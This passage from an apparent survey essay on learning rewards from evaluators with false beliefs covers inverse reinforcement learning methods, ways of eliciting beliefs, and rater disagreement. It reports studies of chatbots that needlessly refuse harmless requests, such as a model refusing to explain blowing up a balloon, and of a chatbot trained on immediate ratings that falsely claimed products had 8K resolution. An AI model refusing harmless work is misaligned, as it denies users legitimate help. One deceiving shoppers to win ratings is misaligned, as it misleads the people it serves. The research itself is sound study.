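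The researchers included a request in the test only if human annotators judged that a chatbot could safely answer it, given enough context. Any request that the annotators wrongly thought dangerous would have been left out, so these judgements don't show that people are free of the models' exaggerated caution.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that stock refusal phrases in training data can make a model overcautious, even when no one holds a false belief about danger. They trained small language models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Examples of the second kind usually begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. A version of Llama trained on both the phrase and the reason complied with only 39 per cent of harmless requests in a standard test, and refused to explain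 how to blow up a balloon. When trained on the reason alone, it complied with 71 per cent, and when the reason also named the requested action, with 80 per cent. It still rejected at least 94 per cent of harmful requests in each case.

Nobody in this experiment thought that balloons were dangerous. The model apparently learned from the stock phrase to react to alarming words such as "blow up" rather than to what the user wanted. This shows that alarming words can be enough to cause needless refusals, but not that they explain all of them. Kim and Kim trained their models directly on sample responses, without raters or a reward model.

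Company policy is another possible cause. A company may tell raters to prefer refusals on some subjects because it fears lawsuits or bad publicity, much as a surgeon may avoid adrenaline that she knows is safe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that written instructions can change a model's behaviour without any human raters. They trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to play down the same values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and they measured agreement rather than refusals.

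### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model can also acquire preferences before it learns from any rater, during pretraining, when the underlying language model learns to predict text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

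The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly the same. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap. Since the raters' choices were the same for both models, the remaining difference must have come from the language models used as starting points.

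Christian and colleagues did not test beliefs about danger, but exaggerated fears could plausibly persist in the same way. For example, the web contains many warnings about swimming after lunch. Lin and colleagues tested models trained mainly to imitate text and found that the best was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as expected if they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Today's models are far more accurate, but the result shows that a model can learn a myth without raters introducing it. The false medical claims that language models have repeated may have entered in this way too.

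Each of these causes would respond to a different change:

| Possible cause | What should reduce the needless caution |
|---|---|
| Alarming words | Rewording the request without changing its meaning |
| Company policy | New guidelines for the same raters |
| Raters' false beliefs | Raters who know the facts, under the same guidelines |
| Pretraining | A different underlying language model, with the same preference data |

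Researchers could change one of these at a time and retrain the reward model. They should include myths that involve no alarming words, such as the one about swimming, because a chatbot that warns against a swim after lunch is not reacting to the wording. The evidence that alarming words cause exaggerated caution is the strongest so far. Raters' false beliefs are also a plausible cause, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

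### When safety raters disagree

Raters also disagree about what is unsafe. Suppose one group prefers a chatbot that refuses to discuss drinking unpasteurized milk, and another prefers one that explains the risks and lets people decide. The first group may think illness is much more likely, or it may care less about letting people take their own risks. As with the driver and the bridge, we can't tell which from the choices alone.

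Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sap and colleagues showing that people's beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys and found that they tended to match the same groups best, notably people from the South and those with less formal education. But the surveys covered social and political opinions, so they don't show whose judgements of danger the models follow.

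Facts and values may be hard to separate even when developers try to teach a reward model only facts. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models trained on datasets of true and false statements usually came to favour left-leaning political statements. This happened even after the researchers removed the explicitly political content they found in the data.

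Raters who agree on facts and values may still disagree because they read the same instruction differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem and argue that developers should write clearer instructions when raters' readings differ, but represent both views when their values really differ, perhaps with personalized models. Neither response suits a disagreement about facts, because one group may be wrong.

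Raters can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words. Across pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

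The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. Demographic and ideological differences explained little of the inconsistency, though groups may still have differed in their harm ratings.

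Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore tend to make a reward model more cautious, whether or not the extra caution was justified. It would not remove firmly held false beliefs, because a rater who has believed since childhood that swimming after lunch is dangerous will give the same answer however the developers word the question.

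## Estimating the evaluator's beliefs together with their values

Designers who don't know what an evaluator believes can try to infer her beliefs from her behaviour and correct for them. For the driver who avoids the bridge, they would have to find both the 20 per cent risk she believes in and the 100 minutes she would lose to an accident. Her trips show only that the two multiply to 20. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two numbers, each of which needs extra information or an extra assumption.

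### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

Reddy and colleagues use tasks whose goals the designers know. If a player's goal is known and she plans sensibly, her mistakes must come from false beliefs or random error. The algorithm first estimates her internal dynamics, p̃, from her attempts at several such tasks. It then infers what she wants in a new task by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, using p̃ in place of the real dynamics.

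To estimate p̃, the algorithm assumes that she believes the same things in every task. Her Q differs from task to task because the goals differ. For each task i, it should satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ p̃(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)]

where Rᵢ is the known reward and Vᵢ is the value of continuing under the softmax rule. The algorithm searches for the p̃ and Qᵢ that make her recorded actions most probable, with a penalty whenever the two sides of the equation differ. Without the penalty, it could fit her actions using Q values that no set of beliefs would produce.

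One known goal is usually not enough to identify her beliefs. If the only target is the top right corner of a grid, any button she presses fits the belief that it leads straight to that corner. Once she has tried to reach many different squares, a single set of beliefs has to account for all her choices. Reddy and colleagues note that the algorithm could in principle learn from tasks with unknown goals too, but in practice they usually found it too hard to recover the beliefs that way.

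In one simulation, users had mixed up the direction buttons on a grid of 49 squares. The estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as the number of known targets grew, and a standard method could then recover their rewards. In another, a user moved a point towards a target as if inertia did not exist, and kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly recovered this false belief and left the user's true beliefs unchanged. It had 1,000 demonstrations of each task, far more than most people would provide.

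Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, in which the landing pad could be in any of nine places. The researchers looked for game physics under which the players' actions would make more sense, and found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

The researchers could not observe the players' beliefs directly, so they tested their estimate of those beliefs by using it to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the system predicted where she would expect the lander to go in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that position in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

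The results show more clearly that the estimated physics was useful than that players believed in it. The assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would also help someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. They also did not use the players' estimated physics to infer unknown goals, and tried that kind of inference only in simulation.

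To apply the method to the driver, designers could build a driving game that deducts one point per minute and 100 points per accident. If she avoids the game's bridge as often as the real one, then 10 + 100p̃ = 30, and she must believe the risk is 20 per cent. But this would help interpret her real trips only if she expects both bridges to be equally dangerous and cares only about points while playing. Someone who dreads accidents might avoid simulated ones too.

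### Estimating both at once

Other methods estimate beliefs and values from the same behaviour, without any known goals. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat the reward, the person's internal dynamics and the real dynamics as unknown. Their algorithm adjusts all three to maximize

Σ [log π(a | s) + log p(s′ | s, a)]

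over every recorded step, where π(a | s) is the probability that the person chooses action a. This probability depends on the reward and on her internal dynamics, while p describes what really happens. Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from fewer demonstrations. If an expert avoids an action, that is a clue to where it leads, even if nobody has recorded the outcome.

Reddy and colleagues point out that the method's original experiments kept the expert's beliefs equal to the real dynamics. They adapted the method to allow false beliefs and tested it on their simulated users. It learned rewards that were better than chance but much worse than those from their own two-stage method. They connect this weaker performance with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

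Many pairs of p̃ and L fit the driver's choices, and the pair the algorithm picks can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the algorithm starts from a risk of 1 per cent and a loss of 100 minutes, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the fit fastest. If it measures the loss in minutes, almost all the change goes into the belief, and it ends at 20 per cent and 100 minutes, which happens to be right. If it measures the loss in years, it ends at about 1.1 per cent and 1,900 minutes, so the driver appears well informed about the risk but terrified of accidents.

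Gong and Zhang's method, which infers both beliefs and values from ratings, also depends partly on its starting guesses. INTERPOLE, the method for inferring doctors' beliefs, avoids the problem by not estimating a reward.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the extra assumption explicit. Their algorithm maximizes the average over recorded steps of

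log π(a | s) + λ log p̃(s′ | s, a)

The second term is larger when the expert's internal dynamics give a high probability to what really happened next. The number λ represents how accurate the designers think the expert's beliefs are.

The researchers tried three values of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where an expert travelled from one corner to the opposite one. The learned reward should have been entirely on the goal. The algorithm put 21 per cent of it there with λ = 0.001, 43 per cent with λ = 0.5 and 41 per cent with λ = 10. With the smallest λ, it also inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. An algorithm that can choose the expert's beliefs freely may therefore attribute wishful thinking to her. On simulated robots, two versions of the method did better than earlier methods in six of nine settings. Wei and colleagues leave biased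 demonstrators to future work.

### What trust in the expert does to a superstitious one

Suppose the driver makes 1,000 trips, crosses the bridge on 198 of them and has two accidents. The second term in Wei and colleagues' formula is largest when p̃ matches this record, at about 1 per cent. The algorithm can fit her choices equally well with this belief by raising the penalty for an accident to about 2,000 minutes. The estimate of her belief is therefore about 1 per cent for any λ above zero. The method makes the same error as the matched-dynamics assumption, even though it allows for false beliefs.

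The size of λ matters only when something else limits the reward. If the designers already know that an accident is as bad for her as losing 100 minutes, the estimated belief is about 19 per cent with λ = 0.5. With λ = 10 it falls to about 10 per cent, because the designers' trust in her knowledge outweighs much of the evidence from her choices.

A surgeon who never injects adrenaline into fingers leaves no record of what happens after such an injection, so the second term does not constrain the estimate of her beliefs about it. Designers could add other surgeons' records, much as Wei and colleagues used a separate set of transitions for their simulated robots, but the method would then assume that she knew the results of injections she had never seen.

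When λ is large, the method also plans for the worst outcomes in situations the data do not cover. This precaution is sensible, but it can preserve a taboo, as can the AI Clinician's exclusion of rare transitions. If no surgeon in the data has injected adrenaline into a finger, the method will plan as though the injection ends badly.

### Separating rewards from expectations in comparisons

When evaluators compare clips, designers may not need to estimate the evaluators' internal dynamics. They can use the score Marklund and Van Roy proposed, which adds the evaluator's expectations, V, to the rewards, r, inside the clip. An algorithm fits r and V separately, and designers then train a system on r alone.

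The two functions are separable because V counts only at the end of a clip. If both clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards. Suppose the driver watches clips of two complete trips to work, one by each road, with no accident in either. She can see that the shortcut took 10 minutes and the detour 16, so she prefers the shortcut clip about 65 per cent of the time. When the clips stop at the entrances to the two roads, she prefers the detour, because she expects the rest of the trip to take 30 minutes by the shortcut. The algorithm can fit both choices with a reward of −1 per minute and a V that includes her false fear of the shortcut.

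Marklund and Van Roy prove a more general result from two axioms. The first is that the person prefers whichever endless future, or gamble between such futures, has the higher expected total reward under some reward function. The second is that she has a fixed belief about how things will continue, and prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the future she imagines after it. This belief may be completely false, but it must imply that the starting point doesn't affect how much time the system spends in each state in the long run.

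The theorem implies that some r and V will then reproduce all her preferences between clips. Any r that can be paired with some V to do this also ranks endless futures as she does. Designers can therefore learn what she wants without knowing whether her expectations are true.

The second axiom fits poorly when the evaluator fears death or permanent injury, since she expects everything to be different afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states and actions can repair some violations of the axiom.

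They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One knew that walls blocked the robot. The other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she considered every corner close to the goal. The algorithm recovered the same reward from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

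Learning was slower when the differences in V were larger, which would be a problem when learning from evaluators with strong fears. Comparing only clips that ended in the same state removed much of the delay. The simulated people judged clips exactly as the algorithm assumed, so the experiment doesn't show that real people judge this way.

The method also works if people consider only the rewards inside the clip, because the algorithm can set V to zero everywhere. It fails if they judge each action by its advantage and have false beliefs. The table shows whether a reward learned from unlimited data matches what the person wants. Its entries for people who judge by advantages assume that the designers know the real dynamics.

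| What the person judges by | Algorithm assumes rewards inside the clip | Algorithm assumes advantages | Algorithm assumes rewards plus expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantages | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Rewards plus expectations | No | No | Yes |

### When the imagined harm is inside the clip

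Marklund and Van Roy assume that the evaluator can tell, at least to some extent, whether her goals are being met in the clip. If she is wrong about that, her false belief still enters the learned reward. Suppose a woman watches clips of a care robot scanning her father with a harmless infrared sensor that she believes burns him. She marks down every second of scanning. Because she thinks the harm happens during the clip, the algorithm cannot attribute her error to V and learns a penalty for scanning instead.

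Harm that she expects later can also end up in r if the designers' state description omits something she considers important. Suppose a superstitious driver thinks that crossing the bridge brings a week of bad luck, which she counts as 20 lost minutes. The clips of both full trips end in the state "at work", so V cancels. She still prefers the detour by 14 minutes, and the algorithm fits this preference with a penalty of 20 for the bridge. Designers could fix this by recording in the state whether the car has crossed the bridge, but they would first have to know about the superstition.

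Separating beliefs from values is even harder with single chatbot answers. Each answer leaves the conversation in a different state, so raters never compare two different answers that lead to the same state. If a rater prefers a warning about swimming after lunch, the algorithm can explain her choice equally well by the words themselves or by what she expects to happen to the child.

### Modelling what the evaluator thinks she sees

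Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address mistakes about what a clip contains. They cite an early experiment in which people gave good ratings to a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. Designers who know what the evaluators believed can attribute the good ratings to grasping instead of to what the hand did.

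They describe a clip by a list of features, such as how long a trip took or how dangerous it was. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ for how much the evaluator values it. Her rating depends on the amount of each feature she believes is present, bᵢ, while the clip's real worth to her depends on the true amount, tᵢ:

rating = Σ wᵢ bᵢ

real worth = Σ wᵢ tᵢ

Suppose the driver rates a trip by the shortcut at −30 and one by the detour at −16. She believes that the shortcut takes 10 minutes with a 20 per cent risk of an accident, and that the detour takes 16 minutes with no risk. Designers who know her beliefs can work out weights of −1 per minute and −100 per accident. At the true risk of 1 per cent, the shortcut is worth −11 to her, so the system should take it.

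Some ambiguity can remain even when the designers know exactly what she believes. If the reward model also includes the bridge as a feature, the same two ratings fit a weight of −20 for the bridge and zero for accidents. A rating from another road would resolve this ambiguity. If she believes that a 10-minute trip there has a 5 per cent risk and rates it −15, the weight for accidents must be −100.

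More generally, the ambiguity consists of every change to the weights that leaves all her ratings the same but alters the true value of some possible clip. It disappears if designers can build the true features of every possible clip by adding and subtracting multiples of the features she believed she saw, even if she was wrong about some clips. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer overlooks a security hole in a piece of code, and her ratings are consistent with a reward that favours security holes. Having her also rate one piece of code in which she does notice a hole removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first one. An evaluator who sees danger where there is none also reveals how much she minds danger, as long as the designers know that she sees it.

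Designers will rarely have a complete list of an evaluator's features and beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a larger set of features can replace the evaluator's if weighted sums of that set reproduce both the true features and her beliefs about them. They propose taking this larger set from the internal activity of a language model, because other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of that activity.

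The proposal uses two versions of the model. The first stands in for the evaluator and receives what she saw. Designers find weights that turn its internal activity into her ratings. The second, more capable version receives the full record of what the system did, and designers apply the same weights to this version's internal activity to score the system. To make the stand-in share the evaluator's mistakes, designers could give it only the information she had, prompt it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy saved earlier in training, when it was less capable.

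Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal, and they describe the stand-in as its most speculative part. A language model may write what a mistaken person would say while its internal activity still distinguishes true statements from false ones. In that case, the stand-in's features would not match the evaluator's beliefs. A less capable model is also not necessarily superstitious, since an early copy might never have learned the myth about swimming after lunch. If the more capable version has learned the myth too, the system's scores will still reflect it.

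### How accurate the estimated beliefs must be

Any estimate of an evaluator's beliefs will be somewhat wrong. For the driver, the inferred cost of an accident is 20 divided by the risk the designers think she believes in, so the effect is easy to calculate:

| Risk the designers think she believes in | Inferred cost of an accident, in minutes | Minutes the system would spend to avoid a 1% risk |
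|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 |
| 5% | 400 | 4 |
| 10% | 200 | 2 |
| 20% (correct) | 100 | 1 |
| 40% | 50 | 0.5 |

A rough correction is much better than none. If designers guess that she puts the risk at 10 per cent, they overestimate how bad she considers an accident by a factor of two, compared with a factor of twenty if they make no correction. But if they overestimate how superstitious she is, the system will take risks that she would refuse.

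Hong and colleagues studied the question more generally, including the worst case. For any environment with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any model of how people choose, they construct a person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as one likes, but whose reward the designers will get badly wrong. This person has a strong extra preference for actions in extremely narrow ranges around the recorded ones. The ranges are so narrow that the preference barely changes her overall behaviour, but it affects every action in the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her biases would have to match the particular actions that happened to be recorded.

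For more ordinary biases they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the person's choice probabilities are from those in the designers' model. It is zero when they are the same. The number c depends on how strongly the choice probabilities respond to the reward's parameters, and the assumption of strong log-concavity is what keeps it above zero. If the only mistake concerns the dynamics, then

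D ≤ 2 |A| R Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the size of the largest reward and Δ is the largest total difference between the person's probabilities and the designers' for any action. The limit is much tighter for people who plan less far ahead: lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes it 100 times smaller.

A bound that shrinks with D can still allow a large error. If the designers assume that the driver knows the true risk, D is about 0.38. But at a risk of 1 per cent, the choices the model predicts hardly depend on the cost of an accident, so c is only about 0.00000016 for costs between 100 and 2,000 minutes. The bound then allows an error of about 2,200 minutes in that cost, and the actual error is 1,900 minutes.

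Skalse and Abate's more pessimistic theorem is consistent with Hong and colleagues' theorem because it covers rewards of any form, while Hong and colleagues assume that a few parameters describe the reward and that the data determine them uniquely.

Hong and colleagues' encouraging result with ten Lunar Lander players also has limits. They trained a program to imitate the players' combined play and treated its behavior as the true human behavior. They then improved the designers' model by mixing in more and more of that program, which real designers would not have. Combining the games also hid any differences between the players' beliefs.

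### Evaluators who are still learning

People's beliefs can also change while a system is learning from them. Reddy and colleagues assume fixed beliefs, which they think is reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot but still finds it hard to control. Hong and colleagues simulated learners by using partly trained versions of a Lunar Lander program as demonstrators. The closer these learners came to the skilled player in the designers' model, the more accurate the inferred reward was. But each simulated learner stayed at one stage of training, whereas a real person might improve while demonstrating.

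Suppose the driver's belief about the bridge falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent halfway through her recorded trips. She takes the detour 80 per cent of the time at first and 48 per cent of the time afterwards. Designers who know that she considers an accident as bad as a 100-minute delay, but assume her belief never changed, will infer a belief of about 12 per cent, which she never held.

Changes like this can help designers who understand how she learns, though not always. Suppose she gives her first belief as much weight as the experience of ten crossings. After 30 safe crossings, her belief falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Another driver starts at 2 per cent and minds accidents ten times as much. The second driver's belief falls to 0.5 per cent, so the two still behave identically.

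Now each driver has an accident on her next crossing. The driver who put the risk at 5 per cent raises her estimate to about 7 per cent and takes the detour 53 per cent of the time. The driver who put it at 0.5 per cent raises hers to about 3 per cent, and because she minds accidents so much more, she takes the detour 91 per cent of the time. The accident lets us tell the drivers apart because it is a much bigger surprise to the one who thought accidents were rare. This inference depends on an accurate model of learning, though, and a real driver might avoid the bridge after an accident simply because she was shaken.

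### When a known mistake helps

Designers might prefer to let an algorithm discover a person's biases rather than specify in advance whether she is misinformed, impatient or still learning. Hong and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who proposed learning general biases from demonstrations of similar tasks but concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. The known goals in Reddy and colleagues' method are one kind of prior knowledge that can help.

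Hong and colleagues also cite Chan and colleagues (2021), who showed that if designers know what kind of mistake an irrational person makes, they can sometimes learn a reward more accurately from that person than from a perfectly rational one.

The driver illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the designers want to know whether an accident would be a loss of 100 minutes or 150 to her. If she knew that the true risk was 1 per cent, the difference would change her expected loss by only half a minute, and she would take the shortcut on 62 per cent of days if the loss were 100 minutes and 61 per cent if it were 150. Because she believes the risk is 20 per cent, the difference changes her expected loss by 10 minutes, and the corresponding figures are 20 and 8 per cent. The designers would need about 270 times as many trips from a well-informed driver to estimate the loss as precisely. They gain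 this precision only if they know that she believes the risk is 20 per cent.

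## Informing evaluators and asking them different questions

Designers could also ask the driver how dangerous she thinks the bridge is, tell her the real risk, or show her how a trip ended before she rates it. Each takes more effort than recording her trips, and each can fail.

### Asking for probabilities

Economists were long reluctant to ask people about their beliefs, because they trusted actions more than words. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that they therefore had to guess what those beliefs were. In one of his examples, a player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which researchers took as a sign that they care about fairness. Manski worked out what six kinds of proposer would do, combining two sets of values with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player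 would accept. Four of the six would offer exactly half, including two who wanted only money for themselves.

Manski recommends asking people for a percentage chance, after some practice on an easy question such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Words are a poor substitute because people can use the same word for different chances. In a small pilot before the 2000 American presidential election, ten people said they would "probably" vote. Six of them put the chance at 100 per cent, and one put it at 40.

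Such questions can reveal large errors about danger. In a 1994 survey, American workers put their chance of a burglary in the coming year at 16 or 17 per cent on average. A year later, only 3 to 5 per cent of a new sample reported one. The same workers, though, were roughly right on average about their chance of losing their jobs. In another survey, 15- and 16-year-olds put their chance of dying before the age of 20 at 20 per cent on average, when the historical rate was 0.4 per cent. Designers therefore have to ask about each danger separately, because they can't measure how fearful someone is in general and apply one correction to everything.

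If the driver isn't sure how likely an accident is, Manski would let her give a range. An answer of "10 to 30 per cent" implies that she considers an accident as bad as losing between 67 and 200 minutes. That estimate is vague, but far better than the 2,000 minutes implied by assuming she knew the true risk.

Percentages work badly for rare dangers. People mostly round to the nearest 5 per cent, and to the nearest 1 per cent near the ends of the scale. Suppose a driver believes that one crossing in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, which she considers as bad as losing 100,000 minutes. If she rounds up and reports 1 per cent, designers will infer from her choices that she considers an accident only as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, and the system will take risks she would refuse. It would be better to ask her how many crossings in 100,000 end in a serious accident.

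Researchers can also pay people for honest answers, using what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. In the simplest one, the person states a probability s and then loses money in proportion to (1 − s)² if the event happens and s² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is p̃, her expected penalty is

p̃(1 − s)² + (1 − p̃)s² = p̃(1 − p̃) + (s − p̃)²

She can change only the last term, which is smallest when she states exactly what she believes. With £100 at stake, a driver who believes 20 per cent but says 5 per cent expects to lose an extra £2.25. The incentive almost disappears for rare dangers, since a driver who believes 1 in 1,000 but says 1 per cent expects to lose less than a penny extra. Manski adds that the rule assumes people are neutral towards risk, and that researchers must be able to check whether the event happened. They could not check a driver's prediction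 that the bridge will bring her a week of bad luck.

### Betting on the bridge

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a bet that does not require people to be neutral towards risk. For the shortcut, the bet could be on whether the next car to cross the bridge has an accident. The driver names a number q between 0 and 1, and a computer then draws another number, r, at random. If r is below q, she bets on an accident and wins £10 with probability 1 − r if one happens. Otherwise she bets against an accident and wins £10 with probability r if none happens.

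Her chance of winning is p̃(1 − r) if she bets on an accident and (1 − p̃)r if she bets against one. Betting on an accident gives her the higher chance exactly when r is below p̃, so she does best by naming q = p̃. If her belief is 20 per cent and r = 0.1, she has an 18 per cent chance of winning if she bets on an accident and an 8 per cent chance if she bets against. With r = 0.3, the chances are 14 and 24 per cent. She can win only £10 or nothing, so she wants the higher chance however much she dislikes risk.

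The bet reveals only p̃, the probability she assigns to an accident. Her trips show that D + p̃L = 20, where L is how bad an accident would be for her and D is any dislike of the bridge itself, both measured in minutes. Once designers know that p̃ is 20 per cent, they can calculate that L is 100 if D is zero, but only 50 if she would spend 10 extra minutes to avoid the bridge even if she thought it was safe. To find out which is right, they need another observation, such as how she reacts to the guardrail.

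Designers should also not let the driver bet on her own crossing. Köszegi and Rabin warn that such bets mislead when people already have a stake in the event, as with the wife who bet on her husband's recovery. If repair bills made money worth twice as much to the driver after an accident, she would put the chance of an accident at 33 per cent instead of 20, and designers would infer that she considers an accident only as bad as losing 60 minutes. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* concludes that any complete solution to this problem needs information beyond people's choices.

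Pride can distort a bet too. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* describes someone who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of finishing in the top half at a task, but would rather bet on herself than enter a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning. A driver might bet on her own safe driving for the same reason. Having her bet on a stranger's car instead avoids both problems, though she may think strangers drive worse than she does.

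Köszegi and Rabin also show how a known mistake can help researchers recover someone's preferences. Suppose a woman sees a fair coin land heads six times in a row and then accepts a lower chance of a prize to bet on tails. After six tails, she does the same to bet on heads. It is much more likely that she thinks the other side is "due" than that she has a strange taste for betting on change. Suppose also that after six heads she chooses to get blueberries if the coin lands tails and huckleberries if it lands heads, and that after six tails she chooses the reverse. Each time she attaches blueberries to the side she thinks more likely, so she prefers blueberries. Someone who assumed she knew the odds could not explain her choices.

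### Correcting the belief first

If designers can give an evaluator the right probability before she chooses, the matched-dynamics assumption becomes true and standard methods work. But evaluators may not believe, remember or act on what designers tell them.

In 2015 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported an experiment in which they corrected the false belief that the flu vaccine can give people flu. The correction reduced the belief, but people who were very worried about side effects became less willing to have the vaccine. In 2022 Carey and colleagues reported that fact-checks of false claims about COVID-19 reduced belief in those claims in the United States, Britain and Canada. The reduction did not last when they questioned the same people again later, even after repeated fact-checks. Neither study concerned reward learning, but together they suggest that designers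 should collect feedback soon after a correction, and should not assume that people who change their beliefs will also change their choices.

Designers should also ask evaluators for their beliefs again after informing them. Suppose designers tell the driver that the risk is 1 per cent, and she lowers her own estimate only from 20 to 10 per cent. She now counts the shortcut as 20 minutes. Designers who think she has accepted their figure will infer that she considers an accident as bad as 1,000 minutes of driving, ten times the true figure.

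A successful correction also makes her choices less informative, because at a risk of 1 per cent her choices hardly depend on how much she minds an accident. It may be worth recording her stated belief and some choices before the correction, and some more choices after it.

Based on their self-driving car study, Dandekar and colleagues recommended correcting evaluators' beliefs about the system as well as the road. Designers could tell evaluators about known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, although some evaluators may lack the technical knowledge to use this. Designers could also alternate between training and feedback, showing evaluators how the latest version drives before each new round of comparisons. This adds little work, because the designers only have to run the car they already have. The researchers tested only how a single video affected choices made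 straight afterwards, so they have not shown that repeated videos produce a better car or that the effect of one video lasts.

A company could use the same videos to manipulate evaluators, for example by leaving out the crashes if it wanted bold driving. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing from manipulating by whether the clips are representative of how the system behaves, and recommend showing an unfiltered sample from the current version.

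That rule is sound but doesn't work well for rare harms. If a car has one serious crash in 20 million miles, a representative hour of video will almost certainly show none, and an evaluator may conclude that the car never crashes. A video that included a crash would be unrepresentative and would probably frighten her far too much. Designers would have to give her the crash rate as a number alongside the clips, which brings back the problem that she may not believe it.

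### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

Evaluators do not need to predict an outcome they can see. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed hindsight simulation, which means simulating what happens after a person follows a chatbot's advice and only then asking for feedback.

In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers choosing among three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features, so the shopper had to rely on its answers. For example, a shopper might need a television with 8K resolution. A language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared pairs of chatbot services. Depending on the condition, it gave its verdict either right after the conversation or after learning whether the product met the requirement.

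The researchers scored each purchase from −1, if the product didn't meet the requirement, up to 1 for the cheapest one that did. Buying nothing scored 0. In one set of runs, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect satisfaction ratings, but its shoppers' average score was −0.71. It had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With hindsight, the average score was 0.18, or 0.12 when a smaller and less accurate model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can raise a shopper's hopes by exaggerating, but the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so exaggerating no longer improves its rating.

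They then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

The difference is large, and the first row shows why immediate ratings could not reveal it. But a language model supplied all the training feedback, and people only tested the finished chatbots. The outcomes were also unusually clear. A shopper can learn for certain that her television lacks 8K resolution, but a driver who sees one safe crossing may think she was lucky and still believe the crossing is dangerous.

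Designers could show the driver many simulated trips by the shortcut, with an accident in one out of every 100. If she scored each trip in minutes, based only on what happened, the average would be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 110 = 11 minutes. This would be correct even if she still believed that the risk was 20 per cent.

This method can miss rare harms because they may never appear in the simulations. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task. If each comparison had simulated an injection of adrenaline into a finger, with a 1 in 100,000 risk of the finger dying, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that no finger died.

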